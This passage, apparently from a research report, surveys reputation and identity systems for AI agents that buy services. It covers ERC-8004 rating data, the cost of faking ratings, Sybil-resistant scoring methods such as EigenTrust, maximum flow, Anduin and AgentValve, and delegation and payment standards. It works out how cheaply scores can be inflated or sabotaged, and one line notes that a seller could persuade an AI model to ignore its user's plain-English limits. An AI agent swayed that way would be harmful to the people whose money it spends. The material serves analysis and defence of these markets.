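The registry has no official score. A program looking up an agent lists the reviewers it wants to count, and the registry returns the plain average of their ratings. The drafters expected other services to work out which reviewers deserve trust. *What is ERC-8004?* (Singh, 2026) reports that people discussing the proposal worried that a single official score would invite monopoly and manipulation.

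In the October 2025 version, the agent's owner uses the validation registry by asking a particular checker to examine a piece of work and mark it from 0 to 100. Since the owner chooses the checker, buyers still have to decide whether to trust the checker's marks. There is no record of how well this works, because the official launch left the validation registry out. Singh reported in September 2026 that its developers had withdrawn it for rework.

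### Mostly empty entries

In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xihan Xiong and five colleagues collected every registration and rating on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base from launch to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but few that a buyer could have hired:

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| No link to a file | 53% | 9% | 37% |
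| Valid file and at least one declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |

Most entries on BNB Smart Chain had a valid file, but more than half of the agents there shared the same stock description of a trading agent. On Ethereum, 446 bulk transactions created nearly half of the entries.

The number of registrations is a poor guide to the number of working agents, but that doesn't mean the owners were dishonest. An owner may reasonably reserve an identity before building the agent, and one platform, Nookplot, registered 6,975 identities on Base and passed nearly all of them to separate accounts.

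The 3%, 4% and 15% figures may be too high, because the researchers counted the services that owners declared and did not test whether they worked. ASPERN's *Rating changes*, a page from a site that tracks agent activity, reports a test of 2,088 agent hosts on 30 November 2026. Only 613 responded, and 279 of those returned a success code. The 613 is probably the fairer count of working hosts, since a working x402 service responds to an unpaid request with a demand for payment rather than a success code.

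In *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David found that about 95% of entries on Ethereum also had no ratings by 9 June 2026, and that other agents had written few of the existing ratings. Ethereum's high fees may have discouraged reviewers.

More than half of the agents on Base had ratings. But 11,800 of those 28,592 rated agents had no link to a file, so a customer could not have found their services through the registry.

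### Ratings with no common scale and no sign of a purchase

The three networks had about 155,000 ratings between them. Reviewers could enter almost any number under any tag, and they used the tags in very different ways:

| Tag | Network | Values reviewers entered |
|---|---|---|
| personality | BNB Smart Chain | 65 to 95 |
| health-check | Ethereum | 3 to 4 |
| trade | Base | always 0 |
| revenues | Base | 50 to 4,971 |
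| review | Ethereum | half were 4 or less, a quarter 86 or more |

A plain average of such numbers means very little. If one pleased customer gives an agent 4 out of 5 and another gives it 86 out of 100, its average is 45. If the numbers are response times, a higher average means a slower agent. Averaging only ratings with the same tag doesn't fully solve this, because reviewers used different scales even under a single tag, such as "review".

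If the scores measured an agent's quality, an agent rated on two networks should tend to do well on both or badly on both. The researchers found 159 agents with ratings on both BNB Smart Chain and Base. Nearly all scored between 90 and 100 on BNB Smart Chain, while their scores on Base ranged from 40 to 100, with no detectable relationship between the two. The ratings on the two networks may have measured different things, but a buyer could not tell that from either score.

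Reviewers also gave almost no evidence that they had used the agents. At least 98.7% of ratings on each network included neither a payment record nor a reference to a task. Some reviewers might have paid without mentioning it, so the researchers searched Base for their payments. Only 6.2% of the reviewers there had ever sent digital dollars the way x402 does, even counting payments to someone other than the agent they rated. A few of the rest may have used free services or paid from another account.

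### What it costs to change a score

Suppose an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, and someone wants to move the average to a target *t*. If there is no limit on values, a single rating is enough, and its value has to be

(*n* + 1) × *t* − *n* × *m*

If an agent has four ratings that average 50, a single new rating of 5 × 90 − 4 × 50 = 250 raises its average to 90. The same formula gives the rating needed to sabotage an agent. The most-rated agent in the data had 1,552 ratings averaging 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have brought its average down to zero. More honest ratings don't prevent this, because the attacker can enter a more extreme number. The registry accepts values up to 10³⁸, far more than any attacker would need.

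Limiting ratings to between 0 and 100 stops this attack, but the attacker can still submit many ratings of 100. The number needed is

*n* × (*t* − *m*) / (100 − *t*)

rounded up. For the agent with four ratings averaging 50, it is 4 × 40 / 10 = 16. A rating cost a typical reviewer $0.055 in network fees on Ethereum, $0.0042 on BNB Smart Chain and $0.0027 on Base, so 16 of them would cost about 88 cents on Ethereum and 4 cents on Base.

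Most agents needed far fewer than 16 ratings. For tags that seemed to use a 0–100 scale, the researchers calculated how many ratings of 100 would raise each agent's average to 90. On all three networks the median agent needed one, and between 68% and 88% of agents needed no more than five. Rated agents had two to seven ratings each on average, so one more had a large effect on the average score.

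These calculations assume that buyers use the average of everyone's ratings, which the standard warns against. A buyer who counts only reviewers it already trusts is unaffected by strangers' ratings, but a newcomer has no trusted reviewers yet. The researchers found that the services meant to vet reviewers did not yet exist.

There was also little money at stake. On Base, the median agent with traceable income had received 70 cents in total, and the mean was $16.74. These figures exclude escrow payments and payments to wallets shared by several agents. The researchers point out that 70 cents is 259 times the cost of a rating, but an agent's past income doesn't measure what an attacker would gain by improving its score.

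The study also did not measure whether buyers lost money because of false ratings. It shows that anyone could change a score very cheaply, but not that sellers used false scores to cheat people. A market with so little money in it also gives honest buyers little reason to write careful reviews.

### How much a median helps

The *median* is the middle rating when the ratings are sorted, or the average of the middle two if there is an even number of them. If an agent has ratings of 80, 90, 92, 95 and 97, adding one of −155,000 moves the median only from 92 to 91. To control a median, an attacker needs about as many ratings as everyone else combined.

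When ratings have a minimum and maximum, the median is not always harder to manipulate than the average. The table shows how many fake ratings of 0 or 100 an attacker needs to move an agent's score across a threshold of 90, if the agent has 100 identical honest ratings.

| Honest ratings | Attacker's aim | Fakes needed against the average | Fakes needed against the median |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50 | Reach 90 | 400 | 101 |
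| All 85 | Reach 90 | 50 | 100 |
| All 95 | Fall below 90 | 6 | 100 |

The median makes it easier than the average does to promote a bad agent, because the attacker only has to outnumber the honest reviewers, not offset their low marks. But the median protects much better against sabotage. Six zeros can push a good agent's average below 90, whereas lifting an agent's average from 85 to 90 takes 50 ratings of 100. With a high threshold and a plain average, extortion like that in The Sims Online would take fewer ratings than faking a good record.

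At the fees on Base, 101 fake ratings cost about 27 cents, plus the effort of setting up the accounts. An agent with two honest ratings would need only three fakes. By December 2026, ASPERN counted 236,802 rated agents, and 92% of them had ratings from only one account, so using a median would not protect against a dishonest reviewer.

Counting each reviewer once would also help, since one account on Base had rated the same agent 1,181 times. An attacker could respond by using a new account for each rating, so a buyer would need to know which accounts have the same owner.

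### Reviewers with the same source of funds

A new blockchain account usually needs some of the network's currency to pay fees, and the public ledger shows which account first sent it some. The researchers traced each reviewer's account back to its first funder, then to that funder's first funder, and so on. When several reviewers' trails led to the same account, they flagged those reviewers as a likely Sybil attack.

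| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Ratings from flagged reviewers | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left once these are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Some of the flagged groups behaved like automated accounts. On BNB Smart Chain, one account funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 ratings, about three-quarters of the network's total. Nearly three in four of their scores were 70. On Ethereum, nine reviewers with the same funder wrote 90 ratings of only three agents, and 80 of those ratings were 100.

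But a shared funder does not prove that reviewers are the same person. The researchers ignored funding from smart contracts, which are programs on the blockchain, but kept funding from ordinary accounts. Cryptocurrency exchanges often pay withdrawals from ordinary accounts, so strangers who use the same exchange could look like a group, as could customers of a platform that gives new users a little money. Tracing funding through several funders makes such accidental links more likely.

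The few ratings with payment details suggest that this may have happened. On Base, flagged reviewers wrote 713 of the 770 ratings that declared a payment, the same 93% share as among ratings without evidence. The researchers take this as a sign that the declarations are worthless, because the registry does not verify them. But 669 of the ratings included a payment code, and every code matched a real payment. All but one of these payments went into an escrow account shared by many agents, so the ledger does not show which agent each payment was for. Either the fake reviewers were spending real money or some of the flagged reviewers were customers.

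The method can also miss fakes. In one case on Base, 80 accounts each gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of those accounts did nothing afterwards. The accounts had received their first funds through a smart contract, which the shared-funder test ignores. The researchers found them by working out who had operated the contract. An attacker who funds each account from a different source would be even harder to find.

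It is also unclear what many flagged reviewers wanted. These groups flooded the registry with uninformative ratings, but they did not always make agents look better. Among Ethereum agents with both flagged and unflagged ratings, removing the flagged ones lowered the median agent's score by 11 points, as expected if they were inflating it. On BNB Smart Chain, removing them raised scores by about 9 points, which is odd if the reviewers were trying to promote those agents. On Base, the median change was close to zero.

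### Recommended changes

*Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* recommends a standard test of whether an agent is active, so that directories can hide empty entries. Each tag should have a fixed unit and range, with one agreed tag for overall quality. The registry should replace the plain average with a median or a *trimmed mean*, which drops the highest and lowest ratings before averaging. It should also limit how much any one reviewer can affect the result. Some developers have already made similar changes in their own software. For example, one modified copy of the registry limits ratings to between 0 and 100, but this helps only people who use that copy.

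The researchers also want each rating to refer to a payment or task that others can verify, or at least to carry a label showing whether it does. This would exclude reviewers who never paid anyone, but sellers could still get ratings by paying themselves. Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) try to deal with this in *Anduin* by building ratings from payments and starting from sellers the buyer already trusts.

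Another recommendation is to make influence more expensive as the money at stake increases, for example by requiring reviewers to pay a deposit that they lose if someone successfully disputes their rating. Like Second Life's rating fees, this could also discourage honest reviewers.

Finally, the researchers suggest limiting the combined influence of reviewers with the same funder and extending the ban on self-rating to accounts linked to the owner through funding. Because these links are uncertain, a limit is safer than deleting the ratings. But 40 real customers who used the same exchange might still count as one. The researchers have not tested any of these changes or how they would affect new agents with few customers.

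They sent their findings to the Ethereum team and revised the paper in response to its comments. The main rules had not changed by September 2026, when Singh, writing for the blockchain company Alchemy, described the standard as a draft whose registries ran on more than twenty networks. Any account could rate any agent, the registry had no official score, and proof of payment was optional. Singh advises buyers to count only ratings that come from known clients or include proof of payment. So few ratings meet either condition that following this advice would leave most agents with no usable record.

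The registries have kept growing. By December 2026, ASPERN had counted about 2.36 million registrations and 911,582 ratings across all the networks it follows. Ten accounts had written 34% of the ratings. Some of these accounts may be automated services that test agents for legitimate reasons, but their ratings are not the independent opinions of thousands of customers.

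## Limiting the effect of fake endorsements

Much of the feedback in the ERC-8004 registries may come from people rating agents under several names. Keeping them out is difficult. *Manipulation-resistant reputation for peer-to-peer scientific publishing* (2026) recounts the computer scientist John Douceur's 2002 result that, without a central authority to vouch for identities, such Sybil attacks are always possible except under unrealistic assumptions about resources and coordination. Researchers have therefore also looked for ways to calculate scores that give fake identities little influence.

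### Why one public score cannot resist fakes

Suppose members of a network rate one another, and a formula turns the ratings into a score for each member. The formula is *symmetric* if the scores depend only on the pattern of ratings, not on who the members are. A plain average and PageRank are both symmetric. PageRank, Google's original method for ranking web pages, ranks a page higher if highly ranked pages link to it.

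Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof reputation mechanisms*, proved that no useful symmetric score, meaning one that depends only on the pattern of ratings, can resist Sybil attacks. Suppose a dishonest seller, Mallory, ranks below Ana, the top seller. He creates a fake twin of every other member and has the twins rate one another, and him, exactly as the real members do. The fake half of the network now has the same pattern as the real half, so a symmetric score must rate Ana and her twin equally. Mallory then controls an identity that ranks as high as Ana, who used to outrank him. Only a useless score, such as one that rates everyone equally, avoids this problem.

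Mallory may not need a whole network of twins. Loiseau (2016), in *Network Economics*, lists a stronger theorem that no symmetric score is safe even against an attacker who can add only one identity.

The copying trick fails if each buyer calculates scores from their own point of view. Mallory can still create a twin of the buyer, but the buyer knows which one is real and starts from their own experience, which includes no dealings with the fakes. Cheng and Friedman proved that some *asymmetric* scores of this kind resist Sybil attacks. One example ranks sellers by how short a chain of trust links them to the buyer. Mallory's fakes are always further away than he is, because the buyer can reach them only through him.

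### EigenTrust and its pre-trusted members

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina published in 2003, gives everyone the same scores but treats a few members as special. They designed it for file-sharing networks, where strangers download files from one another. Each member divides its trust among the others it has dealt with, and trust from a high-scoring member counts for more. Member *j*'s score is

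*tⱼ* = (1 − *a*) × Σ *cᵢⱼtᵢ* + *apⱼ*

where *cᵢⱼ* is the share of member *i*'s trust that goes to *j*, and *pⱼ* is *j*'s share of a fixed amount of trust reserved for *pre-trusted* members, such as the network's founders. The fraction *a* sets how much weight the pre-trusted members get. Mallory can copy the founders' ratings but not their special status.

Mallory can still inflate his score. Suppose *a* is 20% and honest members' ratings give him one point. If he and a single fake rate only each other, the trust circulates between them, raising his score to about 2.8 points and giving the fake another 2.2. More fakes would only divide these five points among more accounts, so the damage depends on how much honest members trust Mallory. *Achieving Sybil-Proofness in Distributed Work Systems* (Stannat, Ileri and colleagues, 2021) describes the same two-account attack on a personalised version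 of PageRank.

This protection also depends on who chose the pre-trusted members. In simulations of a similar system, *Flow-based reputation* (2012) found that starting from pre-trusted users helped against Sybil attacks, but became completely ineffective against one type of attack if the attacker was one of those users.

### Trust as a flow

*Maximum flow* treats trust like water in pipes, where each pipe has a limited capacity. Consider this small network:

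- A buyer trusts Ana up to $10 and Ben up to $5.
- Ana trusts Mallory up to $3, and Ben trusts him up to $4.
- Mallory claims to trust each of 1,000 fakes up to $1,000.

At most $3 can flow from the buyer to Mallory through Ana and $4 through Ben, so his score is 7. A fake that the buyer can reach only through Mallory also scores at most 7, however much trust he claims to have in it. The pipes from Ana and Ben to Mallory form a *cut*, a set of pipes that separates the buyer from everything behind them, and the flow can never exceed the capacity of a cut.

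Mallory can still hurt a rival whose score depends on his endorsement. Suppose the buyer trusts Mallory up to $10 and Carol up to $6, and Mallory trusts Carol up to $5. Carol scores 11, with 6 coming directly from the buyer and 5 through Mallory, who scores 10. If Mallory moves his endorsement from Carol to a fake account that nobody else trusts, her score falls to 6 and he overtakes her. This example supports Loiseau, who says maximum flow is not safe from attackers who want to overtake others, over Stannat and colleagues, who describe it as safe.

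In 2011, Post, Shah and Mislove applied maximum flow to online marketplaces in a system called Bazaar (unrelated to Coinbase's catalogue of the same name). It builds a network from past sales and treats a purchase as risky if the price exceeds the maximum flow between buyer and seller. Bazaar gives a yes or no for each purchase, but an agent choosing among hundreds of data sellers needs a ranking.

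### Anduin's ratings from payments

Anduin, by Ramji and colleagues at Circle, ranks sellers using only payment records, so nobody has to write reviews or put down a deposit. Circle issues the digital dollar used in most x402 payments.

Anduin's network has buyers on one side and providers on the other, with a link between each buyer and every provider it has recently paid. Each link is usually weighted by the amount paid. To rate a provider the buyer has never used, Anduin follows three links: from the buyer to a provider it already pays, from that provider to another of its customers, and from that customer to the new provider. For example, if an agent buys share counts from a supplier whose other customers also buy exchange rates from a certain seller, those customers' payments count in that seller's favour.

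Suppose the buyer has paid its known provider $4. One other customer has paid $8 to the known provider and $8 to the new one, and a second customer has paid $1 to each. Anduin has three ways to rate the new provider:

| Rating | How the buyer's $4 limits the rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Flow | Both customers share the $4 | 4 |
| Sum | Each customer has a separate $4 limit, so they contribute $4 and $1 | 5 |
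| Amplified | The limit is $4 for each customer, or $8 in total, and either customer can use all of it | 8 |

The flow rating is the strictest, but it often gives good candidates the same score, because none can score more than the buyer has spent with its known providers. In the researchers' test, it produced ties for 78% of the buyers. The other two ratings give more weight to agreement among customers.

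All three make new fakes expensive. Suppose Mallory opens a provider that no honest buyer has ever paid. Every route from a real buyer to it must pass through one of his fake customers, and those fakes must have paid a provider that the buyer already uses. Mallory gets the money back, minus fees, when a fake pays his own provider, but not when it pays an honest one. If his fakes pay *m* dollars to the buyer's known providers, those payments form a cut, and his provider's rating cannot exceed *m*, however many fakes he has. To beat the amplified rating of 8 in the example, he would have to spend more than $8 with the known provider.

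### The cost of reaching first place

Ramji and colleagues collected 66.1 million x402 payments, worth $6.1 million, over 157 days between March and August 2026. The median payment was one cent. They calculated ratings from the 90 days to 21 June, then checked which new provider each buyer paid next. The test covers only the 813 of 136,646 buyers who paid an established provider for the first time in the following 30 days. These buyers had a median of 370 candidate providers each.

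The researchers also calculated how much an attacker would have to spend to promote a new provider to all 813 buyers. They compared Anduin with simpler methods, including *collaborative filtering*, which online shops use to recommend what similar customers bought. Here it counts the customers that a candidate provider shares with providers the buyer already knows.

| Method | Ranked the buyer's next choice first | Cost of first place | Cost of reaching the top 25 |
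|---|---|---|---|
| Total usage | 3.7% | $217,539 | $310 |
| Spending by shared customers | 12.1% | $0.02 | $0.02 |
| Collaborative filtering | 23.2% | $358 | $50 |
| Anduin, flow | 4.8% | $4,673 | $898 |
| Anduin, sum | 20.0% | $4,330 | $494 |
| Anduin, amplified | 22.8% | $8,259 | $554 |

The amplified rating was about as accurate as collaborative filtering but 23 times as expensive to manipulate. An attacker would have to spend about $10 per buyer, compared with 44 cents for collaborative filtering. The attack would cost 20% of the $41,331 that the 813 buyers had spent in total.

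Large buyers are much better targets. The largest had spent $12,612 in 90 days, but an attacker could take first place in its ranking for $291, or 2.3% of that amount. Anduin still helps, since the same attack would have cost $1.86 under collaborative filtering, but $291 is a small price for the chance to sell useless data to such a customer. The attacker would also receive any services the fakes bought from honest providers, and might be able to use or resell them.

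A few providers have so many payments that first place in a simple usage count is hard to fake, but faking a place in the top ten costs only $848. The real cost may be lower, because the researchers assumed a fee of 1.7 cents per payment, and facilitators often cover the fees.

The accuracy figures may also partly reflect the circular and linked payments that Ling and colleagues found on Base. Ramji and colleagues removed payments from a wallet to itself, but this would not remove payments between different wallets with the same owner.

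### Ways around Anduin's protection

The guarantee no longer holds once Mallory's provider has an honest customer. In the worked example, suppose the new provider's only customer is the honest one who paid $8 to each provider. The amplified rating is then 4. If Mallory adds one fake customer that pays a cent to each provider, the limit doubles and the rating rises to 8, while the sum rating would rise only to 4.01. The $8,259 estimate does not cover this case, because the researchers tested only a newly added provider with no honest customers.

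Anduin also assumes that the attacker does not own any provider the buyer already uses. If Mallory owns one, his fakes can pay it and he keeps the money. Suppose the buyer has paid that provider $4. Under the sum rating, each fake can add up to $4 to the score of another of Mallory's providers, so 1,000 fakes can add 4,000 points for little more than the fees. The flow rating would limit their combined addition to 4 points. Mallory could get into this position by selling one cheap service honestly, much as James 315 gained an investor's confidence by repaying a small trial sum.

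Honest newcomers start without ratings. A buyer with no payment history gets none, and a new provider has none until a customer of one of the buyer's known providers tries it, so someone still has to risk buying without a rating.

The ratings also measure popularity, not quality. A buyer who paid for a share count and received an invented number adds as much to the seller's rating as one who received the right number. Just over half of the buyer-seller pairs had only one payment between them, and the records don't show whether those buyers were satisfied.

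Repeat business is better evidence. When the researchers counted the separate days on which a buyer paid a provider, the amplified rating put the buyer's next choice first 25.5% of the time. An attacker would also need longer to fake this record, because each extra day counted means waiting another day. But a buyer who never finds out that the data is wrong may keep coming back.

### Curated lists and paid evaluators

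Ramji and colleagues suggest that new buyers start with a curated list of sellers. Reviewers can keep fakes off the list without any payment history. But buyers then depend on the reviewers' judgment, honest newcomers have to wait for approval, and people cannot check thousands of new services quickly. The researchers treat Coinbase's catalogue as a curated list, although Coinbase adds services to it automatically.

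A buyer could instead pay someone to check each job. ERC-8183, a proposed Ethereum standard, holds the payment in escrow while an evaluator judges the work. Unlike payment records, this addresses quality directly. But Ramji and colleagues report that evaluators' fees and minimum charges, for example $1, are far above a typical one-cent payment. A dollar might be reasonable for checking a $500 report, but makes no sense for an eight-cent data sheet. The buyer also has to trust the evaluator, who could be working with the seller.

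### Limiting the money at risk

A limit on each seller's score does not limit a buyer's total losses. In the earlier maximum-flow example, Mallory and his 1,000 fakes could each have a score of 7, so buyers willing to pay each seller up to its score in dollars could lose about $7,000 to Mallory. *MeritRank* (Nasrulin, Ishmaev and Pouwelse, 2022) also points out that many fakes can each gain the same score.

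In *AgentValve*, Zhang, Luo and Kate (2026) deal with this by letting payments use up trust. Their program approves a payment only if the routes from buyer to seller have enough unused capacity. It then sends the money to the seller and reserves that capacity so no other payment can use it. Together, Mallory and his fakes can put at most $7 of the buyer's money at risk at any one time.

What happens next depends on the buyer's feedback:

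- Positive feedback frees the reserved trust and adds direct trust in the seller equal to the payment.
- Neutral feedback, or none before the deadline, frees the reserved trust and adds nothing.
- Negative feedback permanently removes the trust that supported the payment.

AgentValve limits how much sellers can take, but unlike escrow or a warrant, it does not compensate the buyer after a bad purchase.

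The network starts from a few members whom Zhang and colleagues assume to be honest. A new provider can get trust from one of them by paying a non-refundable fee equal to the amount of trust. A provider who pays $5 to enter and then steals $5 gains nothing. An honest newcomer pays the same fee but can earn more trust through good sales.

Buyers can also destroy trust between honest members by making false complaints. AgentValve limits this damage by capping the length of routes and requiring attackers to pay honest sellers before they can use honest members' trust. If routes have at most six links, an attacker can destroy at most $5 of trust among honest members for each dollar they have paid to honest sellers. By contrast, the gangs in The Sims Online could give red marks for free. An attacker might still recover some of the cost through refunds, or block honest buyers by repeatedly reserving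 trust and letting the deadline pass.

The protection is expensive for small purchases. Approving even the simplest payment costs about 4 to 21 cents on Ethereum, several times the price of a typical x402 service. Many purchases would also fail for lack of trust. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 participants from real Ethereum transactions and tried 100 payments of about $12 or less. AgentValve approved only half of them, even with generous limits on routes, and 44 could not have gone through on any route. It approved nearly all payments in denser simulated networks, so it may work better if agents trade with one another more often.

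AgentValve also limits only the money at risk at a given moment. If buyers do not notice before the deadline that their data is wrong, the reserved trust becomes available again and the seller can cheat them repeatedly. A longer deadline gives buyers more time to notice but ties up trust that honest traders could use.

None of these systems stops a trader with a genuine record from running an exit scam, though AgentValve can slow one down. Suppose a buyer can pay a seller at most $10. After a satisfactory $10 purchase, the original $10 of trust becomes available again and the buyer adds another $10, so the limit rises to $20. If the buyer keeps spending up to the limit and is satisfied each time, the limit reaches $160 after four purchases, and the seller can then take $160 and leave.

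## Tying an AI agent to an accountable person or company

A seller that takes $160 and leaves can come back under a new name, because limits on trust apply to accounts and nobody knows who owns them. Linking each agent to its principal would make this harder. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, call this *identity binding*, which means verifying the identity of a person or company and then linking it to an agent or its actions. They compare it to licence plates, which connect cars to drivers through a registry, and stress that the identity does not have to be public.

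### One purchase, step by step

Suppose Dana, who runs a small investment firm, wants her agent to buy a set of company data for $180. Under the scheme that South, Marro and colleagues (2025) proposed in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, the purchase could go like this:

1. Dana logs in to an *identity provider*, a service that vouches for who its users are. It may know only her email address, or it may have checked her passport. It issues a signed *ID token* with information about her.
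2. She registers her agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, with a unique identifier and perhaps a description of what it can do.
3. Dana signs a *delegation token* that refers to both of the other tokens. She limits it to company data and $200, sets it to expire on Friday, and includes an address where sellers can check whether she has cancelled it.
4. The agent presents the tokens. The seller checks the signatures, the spending limit, the expiry date and whether Dana has cancelled the permission.
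5. If Dana changes her mind, she revokes the delegation token, and any seller that checks it afterwards will refuse the agent.

Dana signs with a secret key, and anyone can verify her signature with the matching public key. If the agent changed $200 to $2,000, the signature would no longer match. Most of the scheme reuses OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, the standards that already let people sign in to one website with an account from another, but the delegation token is new. Without one, agents often log in as their users, and *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) warns that outside services can't tell who is acting when they do.

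South and colleagues want limits that ordinary software can enforce, because a seller might persuade an AI model to ignore an instruction written in plain English. But a dishonest seller has no reason to enforce Dana's limit, so the company that moves her money also has to check it.

That company also has to keep a running total. If the agent shows the same permission to two sellers at once, each sees a $180 purchase within a $200 limit, and Dana pays $360. To avoid this, the protocol in *Provable Authority* (2026) reserves the amount against the total limit before it issues a single-use credential.

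The seller can now verify who Dana is, but Dana pays first, so the seller's agent would have to present the same kind of proof, showing which company it sells for. South and colleagues recommend such mutual checks between agents, giving the example of a hospital's agent and an insurer's agent settling a claim, where an impostor could submit false bills.

### Agent identifiers and payment standards

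Researchers proposed identifiers for agents before agents were buying much. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggested linking an agent's actions to its user, its developer and the company running it. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, 2024) proposed identifying each instance of an AI system, such as a single chat session. One instance of a model may work for an honest trader and another for a thief, and a buyer could not tell them apart by a label for the model alone. Chan and colleagues later added that an identifier could link an agent to any sub-agents it creates, which the login tokens of separate websites cannot do. ERC-8004 gives agents identifiers, but they link to blockchain accounts whose owners nobody has to verify.

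Payment companies have gone further in practice. In October 2025, Visa launched its Trusted Agent Protocol to help shops tell shopping agents from malicious bots (Visa, 2025). According to Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol*, Visa-approved agents sign their requests, and the shop checks each signature with the agent's public key. The agent also tells the shop whether it intends to browse or buy, and whether its user already has an account there, according to VentureBeat's *Visa just launched a protocol to secure the AI shopping boom*.

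Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) records what the user agreed to. An *open mandate* contains the user's limits, and a *closed mandate* authorises one finalised purchase. If the user is present, they approve the closed mandate themselves. If not, their agent can create one within the limits they signed earlier. The payment processor then returns a signed receipt, whether it accepts or rejects the payment.

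Mastercard developed a similar system, Verifiable Intent, with Google. *Legal Context Protocol*, a website that summarises such standards, describes three layers:

| Layer | Who signs it | What it contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The card issuer | A link between the customer and a payment card | About a year |
| Intent | The customer | Limits on amounts, types of merchant, dates and places | About 15 minutes, or 1 to 30 days if the agent acts alone |
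| Action | The agent | What the agent did | About 5 minutes |

Someone who steals an agent's signed record has only minutes to use it, but a stolen 30-day permission is more dangerous. Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent (VI)* specification is still a draft, version 0.1.

In April 2026 the FIDO Alliance (2026), the industry body behind passkeys, accepted AP2 and Verifiable Intent as starting points for common standards. Members from Mastercard and Visa chair its payments group, and members from CVS Health, Google and OpenAI chair a new group on how agents prove whom they act for. In September its chief executive, Andrew Shikiar, wrote in the World Economic Forum's *Why trust in AI agents requires open global standards* (2026) that agents were already making real purchases, but that companies hesitated when the stakes were high. The standards were still in development.

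EMVCo, which sets technical standards for card payments, published a draft framework that month. It proposes a shared record that payment companies could consult and update, showing what each customer has authorised. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Proposes Intent Layer for Agentic Card Payments* gives the example of a customer who lets an agent spend $300 a month on groceries. A purchase can look valid to the shop even when it takes the month's total over $300. The draft imposes no requirements yet, according to Subscription Insider's *AI Agents Raise a New Question*. EMVCo may later work on "Know Your Agent" checks, which would identify the agent involved in a payment.

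These efforts may produce incompatible systems. PYMNTS's *Meta and Sierra Build Standard for How Personal Agents Interact With Businesses* (2026) reports another standard in development, with Shopify, Stripe and Walmart among its backers. McConvey (2026), in *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, describes an attempt to connect some of the existing ones.

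These payment standards mainly help shops and banks check a buyer's agent. In card payments, the shop already has an account with a payment company, and the customer can dispute a charge. A data seller that takes x402 payments may be identified only by a wallet address, and its buyers have no right to dispute a charge. So the industry has done most of its work on checking buyers, although someone buying data from a stranger has more need to check the seller.

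### Proving that a person exists without naming them

Dana may not want every seller to know her name. In 2024 Steven Adler and colleagues proposed *personhood credentials*, which prove that a distinct human stands behind an account without revealing who it is. An issuer checks that each applicant is a real person and gives each one only one credential. The proposal develops Friedman and Resnick's idea of a free identifier that its owner cannot replace.

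When Dana uses her credential at a ratings registry, the registry always receives the same code for her. Another site receives a different code, and the two sites cannot tell that both codes belong to her. If the registry bans her code, she cannot get a second one with the same credential. She might get one through a different issuer, so the number of issuers a site accepts limits how many identities one person can have there.

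South and colleagues suggest combining these credentials with delegation, so that an agent can prove it works for a real person. A ban would then apply to Dana herself, but nobody could sue her, because nobody would know who she is. Chan and colleagues describe a compromise in which a trusted intermediary holds her name and reveals it only under set conditions, as internet providers do in criminal investigations.

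Digital wallets that hold official credentials could serve a similar purpose by letting people prove one fact about themselves while keeping the rest private. McConvey (2026), in *EUDI Wallet provides baseline target for standards to enable agentic commerce*, reports that the FIDO Alliance and the European project WE BUILD see the European Union's identity wallets as part of the basis for trusting agents.

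### What binding changes

A registry that records which agents belong to the same person or company can count them as one reviewer. One person could still run a thousand agents, but they would share one vote. Posting 101 fake ratings on the Base blockchain, enough to outvote 100 honest reviewers, costs about 27 cents. If each rating had to come from a different verified person, and a cheat could borrow identities for $20 each, the 101 ratings would cost about $2,020.

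Tying an agent to an accountable person or company also makes it harder to start again after a fraud. The trader with $1,000 of client funds needed a $462 stake when she could recover within a year. A ban that followed her to every new name would replace that stake.

A ban alone would not stop someone whose reputation is worth only $5,000 from stealing $10,000. If her clients could also identify and sue her, the theft would be unprofitable only if they had a better than even chance of recovering the full $10,000.

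A buyer cheated of eight cents is unlikely to sue, but a seller that cheats a million buyers this way takes $80,000. A regulator or marketplace may find that worth pursuing if records link all the sales to one company. Chan and colleagues mention a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by streaming computer-generated songs through fake accounts. They think such frauds may lead platforms to require identity binding. They also expect binding to help prove in court that an agent entered into a contract on its principal's behalf.

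### Names that change hands

A good record is useful evidence only if the owner who earned it still holds it. Steven Tadelis showed in 1999 that sellers can trade names when customers do not notice the change of owner. In his model, good sellers cannot be the only ones who buy good names. If they were, customers would fully trust every name that had been sold, and bad sellers would profit from buying one.

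Suppose the trader with $1,000 of client funds retires and sells her name. An honest successor could earn the same $50 a month, worth $2,500 in total. If building a new name takes a year, during which the successor earns nothing, starting from scratch is worth about $1,962, so the successor should pay at most $538 for the old name. A thief who wants to take the clients' money at once, and would never spend a year building a record, would pay up to $1,000.

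As Friedman and Resnick noted, the right to sell also keeps owners honest until they leave. This works only if customers either cannot see the sale or trust the new owner anyway, so the seller's incentive to behave leaves whoever deals with the buyer worse off.

EVE officially allows such sales through its Character Bazaar. Players buy characters largely for their skills, which can take years to train, but the name and employment history come with the character. A swindler with enough ISK can therefore buy the kind of history that James 315 took two months to build. CCP protects buyers who are deceived when purchasing a character, but not investors who later trust the character because of what its previous owner did.

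ERC-8004 identities are transferable tokens, and the blockchain records when one moves to another account. A careful customer could ignore ratings from before the last transfer. But an owner can instead sell the secret key to the account that holds the token, and then the blockchain records no transfer.

If a verified person had to sign for an agent at regular intervals, anyone who bought the agent would also need the seller's credential. A company is harder to deal with because its shares can change hands while it remains the same legal entity. Customers it cheated before the sale can still sue it, because it keeps its old debts, but its record may no longer predict how it will behave.

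### A new model behind the same name

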